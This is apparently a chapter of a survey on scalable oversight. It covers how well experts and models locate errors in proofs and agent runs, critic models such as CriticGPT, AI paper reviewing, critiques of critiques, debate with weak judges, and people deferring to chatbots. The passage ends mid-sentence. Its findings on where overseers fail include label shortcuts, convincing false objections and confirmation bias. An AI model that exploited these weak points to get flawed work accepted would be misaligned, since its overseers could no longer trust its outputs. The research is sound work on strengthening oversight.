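A model can match a label reliably only if people agree on what the label should be. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two qualified mathematicians independently judged 180 model-written solutions to textbook exercises. Both had a reference solution and saw the same numbered steps.

They agreed on whether to accept a solution 89.4% of the time. When both rejected a solution, they named the same step only 52.8% of the time, and steps within one of each other 76.9% of the time. The 52.8% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, but even its upper end is far below the 89.4% agreement on whether to accept.

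This disagreement between experts limits how well any overseer could score. Suppose each solution has one correct location, each expert independently finds it with probability q, and experts who miss it never choose the same wrong step. Two experts would then agree with probability q², so 52.8% agreement implies that q is about 73%. An overseer as good as one of these experts would match the correct location 73% of the time, but would match another expert's answer only 53% of the time. If several people have reviewed the labels, the overseer's score should be closer to 73%.

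Tyen and colleagues' annotators agreed almost perfectly on simple tasks, scoring between 0.98 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The location of an error is therefore sometimes clear, though it is often ambiguous in a proof.

### What makes a location ambiguous

Experts can disagree about whether an omitted justification is an error. For example, a step in a proof might read "the second case follows by a similar argument". One expert may accept this as routine, while another may think that the argument needs a new idea and mark the step wrong. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to check that the same argument works in the new case.

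If a proof covers positive and negative numbers but omits zero, every line could be true, so the error isn't in any particular step. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark the final step wrong if the whole proof omits a case, and to mark the step that states an intermediate result if only that result omits one. These rules make the labels more consistent, but an annotator could just as reasonably choose the step where the proof first divides the problem into cases.

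**Minor slips.** Suppose step 1 of Solution A said that there are 25 multiples of 4 up to 100, "the largest being 96". The largest is 100, but the count is right and nothing else depends on the slip. The first error would then be in step 1, although the answer is wrong because of step 3.

Kong and colleagues argue that the first error in a model-written proof is often minor, so labelling only that error can draw attention to trivial mistakes. Their annotators read the whole proof and recorded the first fatal error, which invalidates the argument, and every recoverable error, which a small correction could fix. The first fatal error is a more useful location than the first error of any kind, but finding it requires annotators to judge how serious each mistake is.

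**Inherited errors.** Annotators also need a rule for later steps that use a wrong result. Tyen and colleagues had them stop at the first mistake. Pandit and colleagues had them mark every dependent step wrong, even if its own reasoning was valid. Under the second rule, an error in step 3 can make a solution look almost entirely wrong. So two tests can differ in accuracy on individual steps just because their rules differ. The first error is the same under both rules, unless annotators disagree about whether an early step was wrong or just an incomplete argument that a later step misused.

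Which step contains the first error depends on how the solution is divided. If the model had combined steps 2 and 3 of Solution A, the first error would be in step 2. Where a solution had no numbered steps, Fang and colleagues split it at blank lines, so a step could be a long paragraph or a single equation. In about half of the cases where their experts disagreed, they chose steps only one apart. Some of these experts may have found the same mistake but marked it at different lines, such as the line that introduces an assumption and the line that uses it.

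**Corrected mistakes.** Reasoning models often try an idea, notice that it fails, and change course. A reader will call the failed idea the first error if they stop there, but may regard it as harmless exploration if they read on. Zhang and colleagues found that a step-judging model named the wrong step in 37.6% of cases when it couldn't see later steps, and in 15.7% when it could. They attribute much of the improvement to cases where the solution later corrected a false start.

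### Locating errors in the work of agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web, editing files or changing a customer's booking. Its mistakes can be harder to define than mistakes in mathematics. A search that finds nothing, for instance, may be a waste of time or a sensible way to rule something out.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each step correct, neutral or incorrect. Its annotators labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five agents. Once an agent made a mistake, annotators marked the steps that depended on it as incorrect until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. Two annotators gave a step the same label 89.1% of the time. Seeing suggestions from three models could have inflated this figure, but other people who relabeled 100 runs without suggestions matched the final labels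 on 84.1% of steps.

The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly. It correctly located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. The location score was lower than the step score for 19 of the 20 models tested. Part of this gap comes from the task itself, because a single false alarm early in a run makes the location wrong. Fan and colleagues also think that an early mistake can cause so many later problems that it becomes hard to identify as their source.

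Searching for the mistake by repeatedly halving the run doesn't seem to solve this. Zhang and colleagues report that, on another set of agent failures, GPT-4.1 located the earliest error 28.0% of the time when asked directly and only 18.7% of the time with binary search. One wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half. Their own model located 54.0% of the errors.

### Finding the label without checking the work

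A high score for locating errors can be misleading if cues other than the mistake itself reveal where it is. This is a particular risk when researchers create flawed examples by inserting errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three sets of failed agent runs by hiding most of the information a judge would need.

One set contained 311 runs of an agent playing a text game. In each run, an instruction had been added at one step to cause a mistake. In one run, the agent declared that a book was ready to put away, although an earlier step had recorded that the book wasn't there. Finding that mistake by checking the work would require comparing the two steps.

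Xu and Gao instead trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. It scored each step without access to the task or the rest of the run, then picked the one most likely to be faulty. It was right in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, given the whole run, was right in 58.8%. Simply choosing the last step with any written reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, because inserting the error had caused the agent's written reasoning to stop afterward.

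Models trained on these labels learned to rely on this accidental cue. Their accuracy was at least 99.7% on the original runs, but it fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. A developer who saw only the original scores would have chosen the trained models, even though they often could not find the error once the cue was gone.

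In another set, a classifier that saw only the words of the current step located 65.7% of inserted errors but 20.0% of the mistakes that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the agents' own. Because two-thirds of the errors were inserted, both methods had the same overall accuracy, 50.3%. The two groups of errors also came from different kinds of tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

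The wording may sometimes have been a fair clue. Xu and Gao point out that some faulty steps may state their mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to spot it without the rest of the run. But a test can't show that an overseer checked one step against another if a program that never sees two steps together gets a perfect score. Pandit and colleagues used only mistakes that models had made naturally, rather than inserted errors.

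### How much harder is location than a verdict?

Hard2Verify allows a direct comparison, because the same labels give both judgments. If a model marks any step wrong, it has rejected the solution, and the first step it marks is its location. The figures for location below can be calculated from the published averages:

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | First error located | Rejections with the right location |
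|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 67.7% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 51.3% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.9% | 51.9% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.7% | 51.3% | 64% |
| o3 | 75.9% | 45.6% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 24.0% | 41% |

For these models, location accuracy is 26 to 39 points lower than the rejection rate. Some of that difference may come from ambiguous labels, but the strict rule for inherited errors also makes rejection easier. A model that misses the original mistake can still reject the solution at a later step that depends on that mistake.

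Claude Sonnet 4 must often have missed the first error and objected to a later one. It rejected 93 flawed solutions but named the wrong step in 55 of them. Across the whole test, it marked only 27 correct steps as wrong, so false alarms can explain at most 27 of those 55 cases. That leaves at least 28 in which it missed the first error.

The gap in AdvancedMathBench is smaller. Kong and colleagues first scored only the verdicts, then also required the model to find the experts' errors and give sound reasons. Under the stricter score, the share of invalid proofs that models handled correctly fell by an average of 12.3 points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had inadequate support. The stricter score combines location with explanation. Another model assigned it by comparing each answer with the experts' analysis,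 so the grading may have been more lenient about the exact step.

Training a verifier to match experts' analysis as well as their verdicts may also improve its own verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained one verifier to match only the verdicts and another to match both. The second rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted about the same share of valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is only a few proofs.

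## Finding flaws and writing critiques

An overseer can locate an error without being able to show anyone else that it is an error. Suppose a model writes a program that should open files only from a folder called "/safedir", but it only checks that a file's path begins with "/safedir". An overseer who points to that line has located the bug, but another reader still has to work out what is wrong with it. A critique could explain that "/safedir_private" also begins that way, so the program would open files from that folder too. Someone who would never have found the bug can check that explanation in seconds. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that caught a bug of this kind.

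A checkable reason is especially useful to a weak overseer, who can then verify the flaw instead of trusting the critic. But a critic can miss real flaws, which leads an overseer who relies on it to accept flawed solutions, and it can invent flaws, which leads the overseer to reject correct ones. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. If a solution has five flaws and a critic reports four, of which three are real, precision is 75% and recall is 60%.

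### Helping people find flaws

McAleese and colleagues built on the 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, who tested whether model critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, a model wrote that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

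Labelers wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could, either unassisted or with eight model-written critiques on the screen. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote others in two versions, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect.

| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers that labelers criticized | 54% | 78% |
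| Average rating of model answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per answer with a planted flaw | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first two rows don't show that the labelers became more accurate, because they might have accepted bad critiques from the model. The last three rows address this. The people who planted the flaws checked whether other labelers had found them and judged whether each critique was valid. With help, labelers found many more planted flaws, and the validity of their critiques barely changed.

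Even with help, the labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor problems, usually something the summary had left out. The task was also fairly easy, taking people at most about ten minutes. These labelers were weak overseers mainly because they overlooked things, and the experiment doesn't show that critiques would help people with work they can't understand.

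### Can a model recognize flaws it can't explain?

If a model can tell that an answer is bad but can't say why, its critiques will leave people unaware of flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well the same model could generate answers, discriminate (say whether an answer has a flaw), and critique.

These abilities don't have a common unit, since a verdict is right or wrong while a critique can be more or less useful. The researchers put them on one scale by using best-of-N selection with two answers:

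- **Generating** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discriminating** is the average quality of the answer that the model's own verdicts favor out of two.
- **Critiquing** is measured by having the model criticize both answers. A person judges how valid and severe each critique is, and the answer with the less severe critique wins.

For example, suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly. If it answers a question twice, both answers will be right a quarter of the time, both will be wrong a quarter of the time, and only one will be right half of the time. Choosing between the answers matters only in the last case. If the discriminator picks the right answer in 80% of those cases, the selected answer is correct 65% of the time (25% + 0.5 × 80%).

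Now suppose the model finds a real flaw in 40% of wrong answers. A right answer has no real flaw, so the person rejects any critique of it. The person therefore chooses correctly in 40% of mixed pairs by using the critiques and tosses a coin for the rest, which gives the right choice in 70% of mixed pairs (40% + 0.5 × 60%). The selected answer is correct 60% of the time (25% + 0.5 × 70%). In this example, discriminating beats generating by 15 percentage points, critiquing beats generating by 10, and discriminating beats critiquing by 5.

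On the summaries, models of every size were better at discriminating than at critiquing, by about the same amount. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticize, but the gap did not clearly shrink. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques. If so, making models larger won't by itself give overseers access to everything the models can detect.

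The results on other tasks were mixed. Discriminating was also ahead on 3-SAT, where a critique had to name a clause that the proposed answer failed to satisfy. Critiquing was ahead on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions. One advantage of critiquing in this test is that somebody checks the critique, so a model can guess at a flaw and get credit if the guess is right. It can't check its own verdict this way.

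A model may discriminate better than it critiques for reasons other than noticing flaws that it fails to explain. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator could give the right verdict without finding a flaw, by recognizing the writing style of a labeler whose summaries are often flawed.

The gap also depends on how often the two answers differ in quality. If the model in the example answered 90% of questions correctly instead of half, only 18% of pairs would be mixed, and the same discriminator and critic would be 1.8 points apart instead of 5. A constant gap across model sizes is therefore weak evidence that the two abilities improved at the same rate.

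### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied critiques of computer code rather than of summaries. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, on people's ratings of critiques. CriticGPT quoted passages from a program and commented on each one.

They tested it on two kinds of bugs, inserted and natural. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that a critic model missed the bug at least once in three tries, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The natural bugs were mistakes ChatGPT had made that a person caught during ordinary rating work. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

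The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult manuals, but both CriticGPT and ChatGPT without special training caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The researchers thought the humans did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they didn't know some of the software libraries.

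People were much better at avoiding invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than people working alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the trade-off between missing bugs and inventing them matters more now than the exact scores.

A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers controlled this balance with a search procedure:

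1. The critic has to begin by quoting part of the program, which forces it to comment on something. It writes four versions.
2. A reward model scores the versions, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these with another quotation and comment, again in four versions. The procedure repeats the scoring and extending until it has completed four rounds and produced 28 critiques.
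4. It chooses the critique with the highest value of r + λh, where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ sets how much length counts.

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.7. The short one ranks higher when λ = 0, but the long one ranks higher when λ = 0.2, by 1.7 to 1.4. Raising λ therefore catches more bugs but also produces more invented ones, without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for people who rate code, because testing each setting would have required a separate round of data collection.

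They also revisited the gap between discriminating and critiquing. They trained discriminators to say whether someone had inserted a bug, then took the 10% of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the bug in about 54% of these cases. This is surprising if a critique is a verdict plus an explanation, since the critics would then have had to get the verdict right where the discriminator got it wrong.

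This comparison shows that a trained discriminator doesn't measure everything a model can notice. One possible reason is that writing a critique makes the model consider particular passages, while a discriminator only has to output a number. The comparison doesn't show that the critics were better overall, because the researchers picked the discriminator's worst failures and didn't report the reverse comparison.

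CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers reread the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. Some of the difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized.

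On harder code, critiques from an early version of the critics did not significantly help contractors, who had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a difficult competition problem. The researchers had sampled many programs to find pairs this hard but only one critique of each program, and they suspect that the critic also needed more computation.

### Naming the right flaw

To see whether critics reject solutions for the right reasons, Recchia and colleagues used FindTheFlaws, their collection of correct and flawed solutions, to ask models for a verdict and a description of the error. Another model then compared the description with an expert's. One set uses difficult science questions, with flawed solutions that experts had checked and usually made more subtle. In the March 2025 version, Recchia and colleagues reported these results for it:

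| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Right flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.1% | 92.1% | 65.4% |
| o3-mini | 55.5% | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.7% | 95.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 74.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 68.1% | 31.4% |

GPT-4o did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on the researchers' single score for verdicts, but much worse at naming flaws. The researchers conclude that recognizing an error and explaining it are distinct abilities. The table suggests that part of the gap instead comes from GPT-4o's leniency, which the single score hides, because a model that accepts a flawed solution can hardly name its flaw. Still, GPT-4o named the right flaw in at most 55% of the flawed solutions it rejected, compared with 71% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it was also worse at explaining its rejections.

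In early 2025, experts still had a clear lead in one area, Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on formal logic. All five models did significantly worse than an expert at finding errors in arguments about it. Recchia and colleagues added newer models in a later version of the study, and the gap nearly disappeared. OpenAI's o3 explained 86.6% of the Lojban errors correctly, compared with 86.7% for the expert, who remained slightly better at identifying which sentences were wrong.

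On medical questions, the best model named 80.4% of the flaws, while a single clinician named 34.4%. A group of clinicians might have done better, and the questions were unusually difficult.

The science questions have no human score. Instead, the researchers showed o3 the correct solution beside the flawed one, and it identified the first error 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best model that saw only the flawed solution. Models therefore missed some errors they could have recognized with more information.

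The explanations in the hardest set were right about whether a program worked but gave bad reasons. The best model found the problem in 40.1% of them, and human programmers found it in 26.4%. A right conclusion seems to make faulty reasoning harder for both people and models to notice. The programmers also often disagreed about what was wrong, so part of the difficulty may come from unreliable labels.

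### Reviewing research papers

Research papers are a harder test because they are long, technical and full of debatable choices. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and some from three AI models, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code.

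| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but the models' correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewers by a statistically significant margin, and the other two models scored about the same as those reviewers. The comparison was demanding because the scientists chose each paper's best human reviewer after reading the reviews.

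However, the models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers made about nine on average. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a stricter test for the models, but it may also have helped them, because a reviewer who lists only their five strongest points will have a better average than one who also lists typos. Judgments of importance are also partly subjective. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was.

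Many of the models' mistakes came from unfamiliarity with a field's norms. One criticism from GPT-5.2 was that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. This was true, but the scientist who assessed it explained that CERN keeps this information internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it.

Models also reported that something was missing from a paper when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described a correction and gave an equation for it. Criticisms like this are harder to check than a reported bug in a line of code, because an overseer has to look through the whole paper to confirm that something is missing. The critique therefore saves them much less work.

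However, the models did some checks that people tend to skip. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with its code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist assessing this was impressed and said they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

A model may overlook faulty reasoning when nobody specifically asks it to look for errors. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered nearly 150 AI papers so that their claims no longer followed from their results. For example, they lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 but left the conclusion unchanged. Automatic reviews of the altered papers were not significantly more negative and did not focus significantly more on whether the research was sound. Dycke and Gurevych measured the average change in the reviews,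 not whether each review mentioned the planted flaw, so some reviews may still have mentioned it.

### Why precision is easier to measure than recall

Measuring a critic's precision only requires checking the flaws it reported, but measuring its recall requires a list of all the flaws, including any that nobody has noticed. If an expert finds ten mistakes in a paper, there could still be two or twenty more.

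*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published AI papers. One pass listed possible mistakes and a second removed false alarms, leaving an average of 4.7 per paper. To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 reported mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They chose these papers from the ones in which GPT-5 had reported a potentially serious mistake, so precision could be different in other papers.

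To measure recall, they made three altered copies of each of five of their own papers, adding six new mistakes to each copy. The checker found 60.0% of these 90 mistakes on average over three runs. It did best on mathematics, at 66.7%, and worst on incorrect references to other parts of the paper, at 53.8%. If the 60.0% recall and 83.2% precision held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832/0.600), most of them minor.

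That recall estimate depends on the mix of inserted mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues included both simple miscalculations and errors that take specialized knowledge to spot. Natural mistakes in published papers may be harder to find, since the authors and reviewers have already missed them. By contrast, the natural bugs that McAleese and colleagues used were easier to find than average, because a person had already caught each one.

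Another approach is to compare reviewers with each other. If two reviewers notice flaws independently, and the second finds 30% of the flaws that the first found, the second probably finds about 30% of all the flaws. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a single model raised 36.3% of the human criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported. Three models together raised 59.2%. If the models had noticed flaws independently, three of them would have raised about 74% (1 − 0.637³), so they must have tended to miss the same criticisms.

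Even 36.3% may overestimate recall, because people and models both tend to find the obvious flaws, and flaws that everyone misses aren't counted. The measure also excludes flaws that only a model found. About 26% of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of those were correct.

Limits on the number of points can also make recall look low. In Kim and colleagues' automatic test on 78 papers, GPT-5.4 raised 26.6% of the strong human criticisms when it could make at most five points, and 42.3% when it could make fifteen. Its precision was 93.8% with the lower limit and 95.5% with the higher one, so in this case better recall didn't seem to reduce precision.

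Those precision figures may be too high because a model did the judging. GPT-5.2's precision was 88.9% on the same test, but the scientists had found only 60.0% of its criticisms correct, significant and well supported. The papers and reviews may not have been exactly the same, but such a large difference suggests the model judge was more lenient than the scientists. Precision is easy to measure only if the judge can recognize good critiques.

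## Judging someone else's critique or argument

A bug like the one in the "/safedir" program can be hard to find but easy to confirm once someone describes it. If most flaws are like this, a weak overseer only has to judge a stronger critic's objections. But an overseer who can't fully check an objection may accept whichever argument sounds better.

### Critiques of critiques

Wen and colleagues tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, just as verifying is supposed to be easier than solving. They also tested whether this pattern repeats, so that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. They compare the overseer to a manager who evaluates subordinates' assessments instead of going through every detail. If both hypotheses were true, people could supervise work far beyond their own ability by adding enough levels of critique.

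In the main experiment, 32 university graduates answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, with 64 questions per task. They answered alone, after reading two other people's answers (a "critique" in this study), or after reading two answers and two critiques. The scores count correct final answers, not correct judgments about whether a critique was valid.

| Task | Alone | After two answers | After two answers and two critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
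|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level, and extra time doesn't explain the increase. On four of the tasks, people who read critiques took less time per question than people who answered alone. On mathematics they took longer, but by less than a minute per question.

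However, they also benefited from other people's work. A critique of critiques draws on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about five people's effort. The last two columns show what a majority vote achieves with the same total effort. Critiques of critiques beat a vote among critiques by only 0 to 4 points, which is at most two or three questions out of 64, so extra votes could explain most of the gain from adding that level. But the participants did more than pick the most common answer among everything they had read, which would have scored 3 to 9 points lower.

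Wen and colleagues then tested whether people could judge models that outperformed them, using two Qwen2.5 models and harder questions in mathematics and English. The models wrote the answers and all the earlier critiques, and people gave the final judgment.

| Task and model | People alone | Model alone | People reading answers | People reading critiques | People reading critiques of critiques |
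|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In 10 of the 12 cases, people were more accurate than the model had been at the level they were reading, which is encouraging for the first hypothesis. There was less support for the second, since the last level lowered accuracy in three of the four rows. The researchers had removed every question that the model always got wrong. On those questions, all the answers and critiques would probably repeat the same mistake, and an overseer would need the most help.

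Models didn't benefit much from extra levels when they did all the judging themselves. When Qwen2.5-14B read one correct and one incorrect answer, it reached the correct one 55.5% of the time, and 52.3% of the time after two more levels. When both answers were wrong, it almost never reached the correct one. The model is from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

### Adding a critic

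*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a critic helps a weaker model give better verdicts. One copy of a stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its answer. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The weaker model reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, has no critic. Unlike in many earlier debate experiments, neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an assigned position.

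The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require a model to infer a rule from examples. The researchers scored verdicts with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying correct answers and for identifying incorrect ones. The last two columns below compare consultancy with debate. "Checked" is the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did its own work.

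| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | False positives | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
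| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

The critic clearly helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where it helped, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all judgments. The drop was larger as a share of incorrect answers. For example, about 26% of Qwen3.5-122B's answers were incorrect, and its judge accepted roughly 61% of those without a critic and 33% with one, while false negatives barely changed.

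Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals changed no more than about 6% of verdicts in the three successful pairings and had no measurable effect on their scores. A single critique may therefore be enough for labeling answers, though the researchers didn't test whether rebuttals help in training. On code, the judge's score didn't significantly improve when a second consultant wrote and defended its own answer, so extra argument alone doesn't explain the gain there.

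### When the judge can use a critique

According to the researchers, the results depend on the critic being better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and on the judge checking the critic's claims instead of deferring to them.

In the published counts, the critics' advantage over their judges varied. Qwen3.5-122B had a macro-F1 of about 86% as a critic, while its judge scored 66% from the answer alone. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic beat the judge by less than a point or not at all. All five of the stronger models were better at verifying answers than at producing them, so this kind of generation-verification gap didn't predict where a critic would help.

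Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case in which both conditions held in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The problem asked for a tree with n points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The proposer's program used n as the smallest possible sum, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge went back through the problem's examples and accepted the program. When a critic mentioned the true minimum, the judge rederived it and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program would treat that sum as possible, although the minimum for three points is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

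Another judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed a correct objection. A program printed 4 when its input was 0, but the right output was 1. The critic pointed out that the program failed on this input. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for 0, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Tracing the program's few lines of code would have shown that the critic was right.

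Five pairings can't show that both conditions are necessary. Both held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so either condition alone would fit the results. A judge that copied the critic without checking anything would also improve whenever the critic was the better classifier. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within 3 points of their critics' scores, which is what copying would produce. The evidence that the judges did more than copy comes from transcript labels that another model produced and no person had checked.

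Copying the critic is safe only while the critic is reliable. Critics in this experiment had no incentive to mislead the judge, but they still objected to a correct answer in 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle cases and 3.0% to 10.7% of code cases. A false objection to code often describes in detail what the program would supposedly do, and a judge that doesn't run the program may find this convincing.

A critic's benefit also depends on how poorly the judge does without one. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, the benefit fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Keeping the smaller judge but simplifying its prompt reduced the benefit from 14.0 to 7.3. In both cases, the scores with a critic hardly moved, but the scores without one rose. The original prompt told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer's defense and to build its own test, which sometimes led the smaller judge to invent bugs.

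### Deferring to a confident source

People can also reach good verdicts by deferring. In Anthropic's 2022 study of scalable oversight, people who could talk to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than the chatbot alone or people without it. Participants reported cross-examining the chatbot, which would be a useful skill for an overseer.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the conversations and suggest a less impressive explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, participants took an average of 4.5 conversation turns when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Participants did best when they didn't talk to the chatbot at all. This would make sense if they answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest, but they may also have asked more about harder questions. The pattern didn't appear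 on questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the chatbot is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. If the person answers the questions they know and defers to the chatbot on the rest, they get 40% + 60% × 0.7 = 82% right. They beat the chatbot without catching any of its mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer. As the chatbot improves, there are fewer questions on which the person can correct it, so the strategy provides less oversight.

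Recchia and colleagues then gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban. The participants read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to investigate.

GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time without GPT-4's suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

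The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, though confidence rose more when the answers were right. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI."

That inference is partly reasonable. Suppose research exposes 30% of a model's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts 75% confident in an answer and finds nothing wrong should become about 81% confident. But average confidence across all wrong answers should fall to about 57%, because it drops to zero for the 30% that the research exposes. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Unless they had trusted GPT-4 too little at the start, they gave weak evidence too much weight.

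The experiment used short interventions and people without relevant expertise, so it doesn't rule out better methods. But it shows why an oversight method should have to do better than simply deferring to the model.

### Better discrimination or a different threshold

A critique can change an overseer's verdicts in two ways. It can help them tell correct solutions from flawed ones, or it can make them readier to reject everything. Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory. They imagine that an overseer forms an impression of how bad a solution is and rejects it if the impression passes a threshold. The overseer's ability to discriminate is:

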